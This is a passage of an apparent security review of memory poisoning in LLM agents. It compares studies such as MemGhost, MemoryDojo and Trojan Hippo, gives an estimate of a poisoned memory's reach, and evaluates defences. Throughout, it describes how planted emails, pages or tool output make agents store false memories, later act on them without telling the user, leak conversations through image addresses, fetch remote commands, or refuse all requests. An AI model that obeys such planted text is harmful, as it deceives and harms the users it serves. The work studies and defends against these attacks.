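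The highest attack success rate across several kinds of agent and memory system was 0.95. This is evidence that selective memory isn't a reliable defence by itself. The rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary question would bring back the planted entry, because the attacker chose the trigger phrase. Someone has to use that phrase later, or the attacker has to place it in another document that the agent will read.

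The MemoryDojo results suggest that selecting what to remember makes an assistant less likely to store planted text but doesn't prevent it. Mem0, which extracts facts from each session, stored at least a fragment of the planted text in 60.75% of runs, while the other four systems did so in about 98% or more. Mem0's rate rose to 77.42% after the text was improved through practice runs.

### From a stored entry to a changed answer

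A planted memory is most dangerous when the user asks about its subject. In the sleeper experiment, the assistant recalled the entry for 90–98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it recalled entries about preferences and beliefs 3–8% of the time and entries about agent actions 13–18% of the time. The complete attack succeeded on at most 1% of unrelated requests for entries about preferences and beliefs, and at most 5% for entries about agent actions.

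The result can therefore depend on the mix of requests in step 5. If the tester asks only about invoicing software, the Tallow test will overstate how often the designer gets a biased answer, but if she asks only about fonts, she may miss the attack. The best mix comes from real use, with separate scores for related and unrelated requests.

Attackers can also prepare for likely questions. Pulipaka and colleagues reworded some planted memories to resemble requests a user might make on the subject. To do this, an attacker needs to know only the general topic, not the exact question.

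#### The MemGhost results

The attacker in the MemGhost tests can send only one email and gets no feedback. They don't know which model the victim uses or what is in its memory, but they can practise beforehand on an imitation of a typical agent. The planted memories covered health and safety, money, misinformation, computer security and disruption of the user's work. The table shows the rates for the 56 cases the researchers kept out of training. "Complete" means the agent stored the memory, did not reveal it and later acted on it.

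| Model | Background: stored | Background: complete | Foreground: stored | Foreground: unnoticed | Foreground: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
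| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |

The paper's abstract gives only the background figures for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw (87.5%) and Sonnet 4.6 in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK (71.4%). The foreground figures were lower, at 75.0% and 48.2%.

In the foreground, MiniMax-M2.5 looks much safer than the others only on the measure that requires secrecy. It stored the memory in 98.2% of runs and later acted on it in 85.7%. It scored badly for secrecy because it tends to include its working notes in its replies, where an attentive user could notice the memory being stored. If the user only skims the replies, the attack would work about as well as on GPT-5.4.

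A small change in the user's request had a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues added a sentence asking the agent to report what it had checked and done, the complete attack on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 1.8% of runs, down from 75.0%. OpenClaw still stored the memory in 67.9% of these runs and later acted on it in 48.2%. The added sentence mostly made the attack visible, so the user would still have had to notice the report and delete the entry.

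The researchers' choice of cases also raised the rates. They placed each of 200 planted memories directly in OpenClaw's memory and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. This suits a study of how memories get in, because a memory that never affects anything would make every attack fail. But a real attacker doesn't know in advance which memories will work. If the 92 rejected cases had stayed in the test and all failed, the background rate for GPT-5.4 would have been about 47% (0.875 × 108/200).

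With only 56 cases, chance also affects the results. A result of 87.5% is 49 successes, with a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 94%. Small differences between models in the table are therefore a poor basis for choosing which one to buy.

The attack also worked on systems the researchers had not trained it on. With GPT-5.4 in the background, the complete attack succeeded in 80.4% of cases on the agent NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. The success rate was 85.7% on OpenClaw and Hermes after the researchers replaced the agents' memory files with Mem0's searchable store.

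#### How one stage can undo another

Zang and colleagues studied why an attack that does well at one stage may fail overall. They ran four earlier attacks, including the sleeper attack and GhostWriter, on four memory systems, using 100 cases from LongMemEval, a collection of long conversations for testing memory.

Text that the attacker had adjusted to match future questions was easier to retrieve later but harder to get into memory. The adjustment lowered the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also rewrote the text as they stored it, which removed some of the wording that would have matched a later question. When the researchers put the attacker's original text straight into memory, later requests retrieved it 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% when the memory system wrote the entry.

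The second comparison helps in judging older experiments. A test that starts by inserting a false entry directly into memory skips the write stage and overstates the retrieval rate, here by about 15 percentage points.

The researchers' attack, PipePoison, uses feedback from all three stages on local copies of likely target systems. The attacker knows the general subject of the later request but can't query the victim's agent or see its memory. Across 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, the complete attack succeeded 19.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier attack, and the advantage was 16 points on combinations not used to develop the attack. These figures are margins over other attacks, not success rates, but they suggest that keeping a product's details secret gives limited protection.

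### How existing memories change the result

Early experiments took little account of what a memory already contained. MINJA, which poisons a shared memory through ordinary questions, became well known for injection success rates above 95% and attack success rates above 70% on models that are now old. Wang and colleagues add that MINJA needs separate poisoned text for every question it targets and does little to address memory systems that filter and rewrite what they save.

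The January 2026 study of health-record agents that Red Sky Alliance cites questioned those results because they were obtained under idealized conditions. One condition to check in any such test is how full the memory was, because a search of an almost empty store can return little except the attacker's entry.

MemoryDojo has the best data on this point. Yang and colleagues built 31 long sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Before each sequence, they loaded the memory with about 48 harmless conversations containing about 500 messages in total. They planted the attacker's text once, in the output of a tool the agent used during the first task, and tracked it through the later tasks. They ran each sequence with four different attacker goals, for 124 runs per memory system. The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna.

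| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later sessions that recalled it | Later sessions in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.58% | 37.98% | 4.66% | 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 100.00% | 5.32% | 1.54% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 95.97% | 7.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 47.58% | 19.38% | 2.58% | 21.77% |
| Memora | 96.77% | 44.18% | 5.32% | 45.16% |

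The paper's figure for poisoning A-MEM through memory is 4.66%. It also gives 8.06%, which is how often the agent obeyed the planted text in the session where it first read it.

The harmless conversations mainly reduced retrieval. Letta retrieved the planted text in 7.94% of later sessions with them, compared with 55.66% in the same kind of task sequence without them. Retrieval also fell by more than 30 percentage points for A-MEM and Memora. Letta supplies a small core memory in every session, and the researchers suggest that the older material influenced what Letta promoted to that core.

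Letta had the highest rate of action of the five in the sequences without earlier conversations, but it never acted in the sequences that included them. A company that tested only new accounts, which have empty memories, would have concluded that Letta was the riskiest.

The last two columns of the table differ because one gives the rate per session and the other the rate per run. With Memora, the agent acted on the planted text in about one in 19 later sessions, but it did so at least once in 45.16% of runs. The rate per session describes the risk in a single task, while the rate per run is closer to the risk a user faces over weeks of work.

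However, a full memory is not a dependable defence. In four of the five systems, the planted text still achieved the attacker's aim in some runs. In the sleeper experiment, half the cases included harmless existing memories, which usually made little difference to whether the assistant stored a new false one. The largest exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when a separate program managed its memory. Its write rate for preferences and beliefs was 19.0% without existing memories and 39.0% with them. Pulipaka and colleagues could not isolate the reason.

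Attackers can also prepare planted text to compete with harmless memories. The practice systems for PipePoison contain such memories on the target subject, so that the planted text has to outrank them.

### Comparing published results

The rates in these experiments can't form a single ranking, because the attackers had different advantages and the researchers counted different things:

| Test | How the planted text arrives | The later request | What the best-known figure counts |
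|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper memory poisoning (Pulipaka and colleagues) | In one document | Half related to the planted memory, half unrelated | Storage (99.8%), or use once recalled (60–89%) |
| MemPoison (Wang and colleagues) | Through chats with a shared agent, or in outside content | Contains a trigger that the attacker chose | The highest attack success in any setting (0.95) |
| MemGhost (Zhang and colleagues) | In one email | Written to fit the planted memory | Storage, secrecy and use together (87.5%) |
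| PipePoison (Zang and colleagues) | In outside content | On a subject the attacker knows in advance | The gain over earlier attacks at all three stages (19.1 points) |
| MemoryDojo (Yang and colleagues) | In one tool result | The next ordinary tasks in a sequence | Later sessions, or whole runs, in which the agent acts on the text |

MPBench uses yet another definition of attack success rate, which covers only storage. Anyone quoting a figure from this table should therefore also state which stage it measures and what access the attacker had.

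Writing a false memory directly to the memory store can be a sensible shortcut for studying how a model treats it, and Pulipaka and colleagues used it that way. But this method assumes that the write has already succeeded, so the result doesn't measure the risk from a hostile page or email.

#### Automated judges

Experiments with thousands of trials use a language model to judge whether a stored entry or a response matches the attacker's aim. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings. The two agreed in 97.5% of cases for agent actions. For conversations, agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seeing that an agent uploaded a file to the wrong address is easier than deciding whether a planted belief influenced its tone.

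Judges also apply different standards. MemoryDojo counts a stored fragment of the planted text as a write, whereas WhisperBench requires the stored entry to contain the meaning of the whole false memory. MemoryDojo's judge was GPT-5.6-Luna, the same model that ran the agent in the main experiments, so the judge and agent could share blind spots.

A tester can avoid some of these problems by planting an instruction whose result ordinary software can check, such as sending a message to a test address. When software can't check the result, a person should read a sample of the judge's decisions, including cases it marked as failures.

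#### Models without results

The newest models in the sleeper, MemGhost and MemoryDojo experiments are a generation behind in some product lines. The experiments cover OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.6-Luna, Anthropic's up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. None includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

Results for an older model are a poor substitute for testing the current one. GPT-5.5 stored slightly more planted preferences and beliefs than GPT-5.4 but fewer memories meant to change an agent's actions, so a newer version isn't reliably safer or more vulnerable. Results also depend on the product's prompt and memory system, which a vendor can change without changing the model's name. The test record should include the date, model, memory settings and planted text so that the company can repeat the test after an update.

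## Estimating how far one poisoned memory can reach

A test shows how often an attack succeeds, but assessing the risk also requires knowing how much harm one success can cause. An ordinary prompt injection usually affects only the session in which the model reads it, while a planted memory may affect dozens of later sessions or none.

### Why storage widens the effect

The most obvious reason one poisoned memory can reach far is that an assistant can use it repeatedly. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that if untrusted content has a direct path into memory, one injection can affect later sessions without anyone retraining the model. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a test for this in which the tester plants a preference for a risky email tool, clears the agent's short-term context and gives it several unrelated tasks. The attack succeeds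 if the agent still picks the risky tool, although nobody has repeated the instruction.

A stored instruction can also affect tasks unrelated to its source. Yang and colleagues built mixed task sequences in which each planted instruction had an aim in one area of work, such as transferring $10 to a certain account. In four of the five memory systems, the agent sometimes pursued that aim during a task from another area. It did so less often than in the matching area, mainly because it was less likely to act on the instruction after recalling it.

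Links between entries can bring planted text back for an unrelated request. Memora, one of the five systems, links short facts to full records of earlier sessions. In one run, its search returned 12 facts, and Memora then added seven linked records. One harmless fact was linked to the record with the attacker's text, so the text reached the agent even though the search had not found it.

An assistant may also treat a planted memory as reliable because it looks like the user's own preference. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories were most effective when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. The model can then follow the planted entry while still appearing to do what the user asked. For instance, the designer's assistant seems helpful when it recommends the program she supposedly prefers.

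It is harder to show that a model trusts the same text more as a memory than as outside content. Yang and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. The agent obeyed the original planted text in 21–25% of the sessions where it first read the text in a tool's output and in 14–24% of the later sessions that recalled it, which is no sign of extra trust. After a second model had improved the text, the agent obeyed it in 4–26% of the first sessions and 29–64% of the later ones. But the researchers selected the improved text for its effect on later sessions, so the wording may explain the increase.

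The later session may also give the assistant more power. An assistant summarizing a web page has no need to send money, but it may load the planted entry later, when the user asks it to pay a bill. MITRE (2026) found that OpenClaw used a single agent, with the same memory, both to read untrusted content and to take high-privilege actions. OpenClaw required no approval for deleting files, using credentials or sending data out, even when old, untrusted memory had influenced the decision.

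Finally, a poisoned memory can cause harm long after it was planted. Microsoft warns that users are less aware of the danger once the original context is gone, and that investigation becomes harder. When the designer hears about Tallow, she has no reason to think of a page she summarized three weeks earlier. The delay can also let the entry stay in memory longer, because people rarely delete an entry they don't suspect.

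### Spread through shared memories, threads and copies

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists several designs that carry a poisoned memory beyond one user's agent, including a shared memory store, a summarizer that serves a fleet of agents, and a profile that synchronizes between agents. If 40 employees use agents that read one store, a single false entry can affect the sessions of all 40. Deleting the entry from the store protects all of them, unless some agents have already copied it elsewhere.

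A shared chat thread can have a similar effect for as long as the attacker's message stays in the agent's context.

How far a poisoned memory reaches within one person's work depends on where it is stored. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's global memory files and a hook, a setting that can run a command when the user submits a prompt. The change persisted across all projects, sessions and reboots. A false note in one project's memory would normally affect only that project.

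Connected services can widen an attack further. Nelson reports in *ChatGPT’s memory feature supercharges prompt injection* that Radware's ZombieAgent combined ChatGPT's memory with its connectors, which link it to email and other services, to make injections more persistent and more widespread.

Planted text can also multiply inside one memory, as when the designer's assistant stores its own recommendation of Tallow. Yang and colleagues traced which entries brought the text back. Among sessions that recalled the text with A-MEM and the original wording, 60% received only the original entries, 32% received both originals and later copies, and 8% received only copies. With the improved wording, the share that received copies rose from 40% to 63%.

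### A simple estimate

Four probabilities give a rough idea of how many sessions one attempt will affect:

- p is the chance that the assistant stores the instruction.
- s is the chance that the entry survives from one session to the next.
- r is the chance that a session recalls the entry, if it still exists.
- u is the chance that the recalled entry changes what the assistant says or does.

The chance that a stored entry still exists in the kth later session is sᵏ. Over n later sessions, the expected number of affected sessions is therefore:

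p × r × u × (s + s² + … + sⁿ)

The sum in brackets is the average number of later sessions in which a stored entry still exists. If s is below 1, the sum equals s(1 − sⁿ)/(1 − s).

For example, if p = 0.5, r = 0.2, u = 0.5 and n = 100, the product of p, r and u is 0.05. With s = 0.99, the sum is about 62.8 and the estimate is 3.1 affected sessions. With s = 0.9, the sum is about 9 and the estimate falls to 0.45. An ordinary injection that succeeds half the time and affects one session has an expected reach of 0.5 sessions.

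| Chance of surviving each session (s) | Sessions until half of such entries have gone | Expected affected sessions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.45 |

With these values, memory poisoning has the same reach as the ordinary injection when s is about 0.91. Survival therefore deserves as much attention as the write rate, although published tests mostly measure whether entries get into memory.

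The values of r and u are illustrative, but Pulipaka and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 give similar values. For planted memories about agent actions, the model's recall rate was 98% on related requests and 13% on unrelated ones, and its use rate was 83% on related requests and 14% on unrelated ones. If one session in ten concerns the planted subject, r is about 0.21 and u is about 0.45.

u is the average over only the sessions that recall the entry. Averaging over all sessions would give about 0.21, and using that with this r would cut the estimate by more than half. A product that loads every memory in every session has r = 1, so the average over all sessions is right for it. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.99, it would have about 6.6 affected sessions out of 100.

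#### What the estimate assumes

The formula treats s, r and u as constant, although an old entry may face more competition from newer ones. In Yang and colleagues' mixed tasks without earlier conversations, agents using any of four memory systems acted on the planted text less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta loads its core memory in every session. A constant r is therefore a better fit for memory that always loads than for memory that the agent has to search.

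The formula also assumes one reader, one attempt and no copies. For a shared memory, a defender can make a separate estimate for each user and add them up. If the instruction is copied, s should describe its survival in any form, not only in the first entry.

Finally, the formula assumes that an entry is equally likely to survive whether or not the assistant uses it. But a user who notices the entry's effect may delete it, so a subtle bias can last much longer than an instruction that makes every answer useless.

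#### Comparison with measured sessions

Yang and colleagues' tests with a full memory provide a partial check because they include results from both the first session and later ones. Runs averaged about 21 later sessions. The last column below is that number multiplied by the published rate per later session.

| Memory system | Affected first sessions per run | Affected later sessions per run |
|---|---|---|
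| A-MEM | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Graphiti | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Letta | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Memora | 0.20 | 1.11 |

In four systems, between four and twelve times as many later sessions as first sessions were affected. In Letta, no later sessions were affected. These figures are averages. Most runs had no affected later sessions, and the rest had between two and three on average.

### Stolen conversations and a disabled assistant

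A count of sessions doesn't describe what happens in them. In 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT send an attacker everything its user typed. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains the attack on the macOS app:

1. The user asks ChatGPT about a hostile document or website.
2. Instructions in it make ChatGPT save a memory about adding an image to its responses.
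3. In later chats, ChatGPT writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains text from the conversation.
4. The app tries to load the image and so sends the text to the server. The image can be invisible, so the user may notice nothing.

The memory was part of every new chat, so r was effectively 1. The amount of stolen data also grew with use, since each conversation could contain new private information.

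The image trick was older than ChatGPT's memory, but memory extended the leak from one chat to all later ones. Rehberger had reported the trick in April 2023, and OpenAI introduced a check on image addresses that December. The check ran in the app itself, and OpenAI added it only to the web version, so the iOS app remained vulnerable. The macOS and Android apps later launched with the same flaw.

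In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the macOS app by blocking the use of images to send data out, but websites and documents could still write memories. Tenable later found the SearchGPT attack, which again used planted memories to steal data. When a vendor reports a fix, defenders should therefore ask whether it stops the memory from being written, stops it from being used, or only blocks one way for data to leave.

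Rehberger also used memory to disable the assistant. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a document plants a false memory that the user wants every question answered with a maintenance notice. ChatGPT then refuses to help in any later chat until the user deletes the memory. This is a persistent denial of service, but it is easy to notice and reverse. The refusals prompt the user to look for a cause, so s is likely to be low.

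### Agents under remote control

A planted memory can tell the assistant where to look for new instructions, which lets an attacker change the attack's goal after the memory is saved. Security teams call such a channel command and control.

ATLAS covers this as AML.T0108, "AI Agent", in which an attacker can use prompt injection to change an agent's behaviour and then use the agent's tools to fetch and carry out commands. To keep control, the attacker may poison the agent's context (AML.T0080) or change its configuration (AML.T0081). The attacker may also tell the agent not to report its actions to the user. MITRE grades AML.T0108 as Demonstrated.

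Rehberger demonstrated the memory version on ChatGPT. According to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub planted a memory that made ChatGPT fetch further instructions whenever he started a new conversation. He used those instructions to change what ChatGPT remembered about its user and to make it generate an image. He could also send data out again after the September 2024 fix, because OpenAI's check still allowed a cloud-storage domain whose logs an attacker could read. He reported this to OpenAI in October 2024.

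A poisoned memory may contain only a harmless-looking instruction to visit a page. That page may have changed since the attack, so an investigator can't tell from the memory alone what the assistant did or how serious the incident was. The assistant's record of the pages it visited and the tools it called is better evidence.

The OpenClaw attack in AML.CS0051 gives the attacker similar control. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* describes planted instructions that go into HEARTBEAT.md and make the agent wait silently for commands from the attacker's server. This is a configuration change, so it supports AML.T0108 but is weaker evidence about memory in the narrow sense. Researchers carried out both demonstrations, and neither involves a known victim.

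### Grading the harm

Severity depends mainly on what the assistant can do without approval and whether anyone can undo it. The grades below run roughly from mild to severe:

| Harm | Example | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased recommendation | The assistant favours one hotel or invoicing program | Usually, if she notices before paying |
| Loss of service | The assistant refuses every request | Yes, by deleting the entry, though she loses time |
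| False advice | The assistant relies on a planted belief about health or money | Only if she hasn't acted on it |
| Loss of private data | The assistant sends conversations to an attacker | No, although she can stop further losses |
| Unauthorized tool call | The assistant transfers money, uploads a file or deletes data | Sometimes, depending on the tool |

A tool call is often more dangerous than advice because no person has to act on it first. But a biased recommendation for a medical treatment could do more harm than an unauthorized $10 transfer.

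The number of sessions matters most when each one can add to the harm, as when an attacker steals conversations or uses a false payment contact to misdirect invoices. If the attacker wants a single password, the first successful session does nearly all the damage, so the chance of at least one success is the better measure.

### Is memory poisoning always worse than ordinary injection?

A planted memory can affect more sessions on average than an ordinary injection and still be less likely to affect any. In the illustration above, the ordinary injection has a 50% chance of affecting a session. If later sessions are independent, the planted memory has about a 45% chance of affecting at least one of the next 100 when s = 0.99, and about 24% when s = 0.9. In the first case, the average is higher because the attacks that work affect about seven sessions each. An attacker who needs only one success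 would do slightly better with the ordinary injection.

A stored entry can also have no effect if the user never raises its subject, older memories outweigh it, or someone deletes it. In the tests of Letta with a full memory, all the measured harm came from the ordinary injection in the first session.

Ordinary injection can do irreversible damage by itself. MITRE lists data theft (AML.T0086) and data destruction (AML.T0101) through an agent's tools as separate techniques, and neither requires memory. It grades both as Realized, a higher grade of evidence than it gives memory poisoning. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the attacker gains nothing by repeating the instruction a week later.

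The comparison also depends on how often people encounter the original text. An injection in a popular web page may affect thousands of users for one session each, while a planted memory may affect one user many times. If an assistant keeps rereading the same email or document, the injection can recur each time without anything being stored in memory.

Memory poisoning gives the attacker a clear advantage when the harm depends on a future event, such as a later conversation or the arrival of an invoice.

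## Preventing harmful memories from being stored and used

A defender can stop a planted memory at any stage. In the estimate above, checking memories before they are stored lowers p, giving them an expiry date lowers s, keeping them separate lowers r, and requiring fresh approval for important actions lowers u. Each of these defences also interferes with legitimate memories, so the right choice depends on what people use the assistant for.

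### Rules in software and instructions to a model

A developer who wants to keep the contents of emails out of an assistant's memory can instruct the model in the system prompt not to save anything it reads in an email. Or she can change the program around the model so that opening the inbox sets a flag that disables the save function.

The sentence in the system prompt and the attacker's email are in the same context, and both affect what the model does. An attacker can therefore search for wording that overrides the sentence. But no wording in an email can clear the flag, because the program handles the flag without input from the model.

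Pulipaka and colleagues tested how well instructions protect against an attack that adapts to them. They tried hand-written instructions, instructions refined by an automated search, and markers around outside text with a reminder not to save anything from it. The table shows how often each model stored a planted preference or belief. The top row is the original attack without a defence, and the other rows are the attacks adapted to each defence.

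| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Hand-written instructions | 93.2% | 90.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| Refined instructions | 2.6% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 25.2% |
| Marked outside text | 84.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 67.4% |
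| Hand-written instructions and marking | 26.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 56.4% |

Instructions can work very well, but wording that protects one model may not protect another. Testing them only against the original attack can also overstate how well they work. On Kimi K2.6 with the refined instructions, the original attack succeeded 6.2% of the time, but the adapted attack succeeded 64.6% of the time. With either set of instructions, the models still saved memories when users asked them to.

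Software rules fail in other ways. A rule about email doesn't cover calendar invitations unless the developer included them, and a flag blocks true statements as well as false ones because it can't distinguish them. Many defences combine a model with a rule, so that a second model scores an entry and a program applies a fixed threshold to the score. An attacker can't change the threshold but can still try to influence the score.

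### Before a memory is written

#### No automatic writes after reading untrusted content

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested four software rules on a simulated email assistant. In the Trojan Hippo attack, a single email plants a memory in the assistant. When the user later raises a sensitive subject, the memory makes the assistant send her message to the attacker. To try to get past each rule, an automated search rewrote the attack email over up to 40 rounds.

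The table gives the share of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro that succeeded after 100 harmless sessions, for four kinds of memory. The last column is the average success rate on ordinary tasks with a searchable store and no attack.

| Rule | Saved list | Mem0 | Searchable store of past chats | Recent history kept in context | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
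| Store only the user's messages | n/a | 10% | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| No writes after reading untrusted content | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 71% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | n/a | 89% |
| No sending once untrusted content is involved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

Each attack figure comes from 60 runs, so even a 0% leaves room for a true rate of about 5%.

Blocking memory writes after the assistant reads untrusted content stops nearly all the attacks, but the assistant then saves nothing from the rest of that session, including what the user herself says. Two of the seven kinds of task failed completely: recalling something from a session in which the assistant had read the inbox, and writing a reply based on such a memory.

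Storing only the user's messages avoids some of this loss, but the assistant forgets its own suggestions. With the searchable store, Gemini's success rate at recalling them fell from 95% to 25%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 100% to zero. The rule also doesn't stop attacks through pre-filled links or pasted prompts, which count as the user's messages. Das and colleagues didn't apply the rule to the saved list, where planted text could make the model call the save tool directly.

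The length limit can separate a trigger from its instruction, but it is a weaker defense because an attacker can write something shorter.

Das and colleagues found that the best rule for a searchable memory store depends on the user. Blocking writes after the assistant reads untrusted content suited people who mostly want it to recall things, while storing only user messages suited people who use it heavily for email.

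The flag has to last for the whole session, whichever rule a product uses. Rehberger's attack on Gemini took effect only after the user's next reply, so a flag that cleared with each new message would have missed it. If a background process writes memories later, it also needs a record of which parts of the conversation came from outside sources.

#### Asking the user

A confirmation step should show the user the exact entry, where it came from and any existing entry it would replace, rather than only asking "Save this preference?"

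If an assistant asks users to confirm every entry, they will tend to stop reading a box they see 20 times a day. Microsoft also points out that assistants usually write memories asynchronously, when the user may not be present to approve them. It therefore makes sense to ask only about entries that could cause serious harm, and to hold those entries back until the user returns.

Confirmation also relies on the user knowing the right answer. The designer would recognize that she had never chosen Tallow, but a bookkeeper who sees a supplier's new bank details can't tell from the confirmation box whether they are genuine. None of the experiments in this section measured how often real users would catch a false entry.

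#### Checking that the write matches the request

Software can compare a proposed memory write with what the user asked for. The designer asked only for a summary, so saving a preference about invoicing software would not match the request.

Microsoft describes such a check in *Guarding AI memory*, its June 2026 account of how it protects Microsoft 365 Copilot. The company says classifiers inspect content for prompt injection and remove any they find before anything is stored. Copilot is also "designed to run Task Adherence checks on every explicit memory write", which look for tool calls that don't fit the user's intent. Microsoft published no success rates for either check.

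Comparing memory writes with the user's explicit requests does little when an assistant has a standing policy of saving useful details, because the user requested almost none of those writes. Broad requests cause a similar problem. If a bookkeeper asks the assistant to update the supplier records from this week's email, saving a fraudster's account number matches her request.

Microsoft's account also sets out five design principles:

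1. **Establish intent and provenance before persistence.** Store an entry only if it reflects what the user legitimately wants, and record where it came from.
2. **Enforce boundaries outside the model.** Let deterministic software control access to memory and keep users, agents and organizations apart.
3. **Treat retrieval as a risk decision.** Check an entry's relevance, age and signs of tampering again before using it.
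4. **Provide full lifecycle visibility for security teams.** Record what changed, when, why and from where.
5. **Keep users in control.** Let people see how memory affects their experience, and let them edit or delete it.

These principles are sensible, and the experiments in this section support the second in particular. But the principles describe what Microsoft says it is working toward, so customers can't assume they are all finished features.

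#### Filters and the plain false fact

Prompt injection filters look for text that tries to give the model orders, but an attacker can plant a memory without giving any. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied this in *When Agents Remember Too Much* with an attack called GhostWriter, which arrives by email or calendar invitation. They wrote 16 scenarios in two styles. In one style, an email orders the assistant to copy a certain address on all correspondence with a client. In the other, the email introduces the owner of that address as a new colleague who handles records, and politely asks people to include her.

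PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite versions. A second filter, DataFilter, flagged none of them. Dash and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests and concluded that existing injection defences give incomplete coverage.

A plain false statement gives a filter even less to detect than the polite email, which still contains a request. Suppose a message states that a timber supplier has changed its bank account. A real supplier and a fraudster could send exactly the same sentence, so no program can tell them apart from the sentence alone. That requires checking who sent the message and whether the account belongs to the supplier. A better injection filter would help with hidden commands but not with false statements like this one.

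Splitting an attack into pieces defeats checks in a related way. The *MemPoison* benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), which is separate from the attack of the same name, contains 1,227 cases of three kinds. Some plant one openly harmful entry. Others spread the attack over several harmless-looking entries, for instance that a company has two servers for releasing software, that the new one is faster, and that it has a certain address. The rest plant an entry that matters only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report.

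The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often the poisoned memory changed the answer under some of the defences:

| Defence | One harmful entry | Split across entries | Waits for a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model judges each write | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
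| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Several defences together | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all attacks that used one harmful entry, but it let through over a fifth of those split across entries, because each piece looked harmless on its own. Combining defences worked best, and accuracy on clean tasks fell only from 94.40% to 93.77%. But the attacks did not adapt to the defences, which would probably do worse against a determined attacker.

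#### Scoring each entry

Torres and colleagues designed a defence against GhostWriter called AM-Sentry. It has three write policies of increasing strictness and an optional screen at retrieval. In the mildest policy, a language model simply decides whether an entry would be useful. The middle policy shows how scoring works. A model rates four things from 0 to 1: how clearly identified the source is (o), how reliable the information is (r), what type of entry it is (t), and how useful it would be (u). Ordinary software then calculates a usefulness score U and a vulnerability score V:

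U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The software stores the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, a preference 0.5, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. An email from an untrusted sender has a source score of 0.2. An instruction from such a sender therefore has a V of 0.8, and the software rejects it.

A false payment contact from the same sender has a V of only 0.08. If the model rates it as essential but unreliable, U is 0.6 and the software stores it. V can't exceed 0.1 for a contact or 0.5 for a preference, so on these scores the vulnerability test can't reject the false contact or the Tallow note, whoever sent them. The formula is based on the assumption that the danger comes from instructions, and injection filters let plain facts through because they are based on the same assumption.

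The strictest policy uses seven ratings, including whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour and whether it overrides sensitive data. It immediately rejects any entry that rates low on the first of these. A second model then checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first model. This policy would probably stop the false contact, which would rate 0 for its untrusted source and 0 for overriding sensitive data. The entry would then need perfect ratings on four other items to reach the threshold.

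The results for the polite emails follow the same order. Without a defence, GhostWriter's text entered memory in about 98% of attempts. The middle policy still let in 70% or more with most models. The strictest policy let in an average of 15% with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, so how well the defence works depends on the model doing the scoring.

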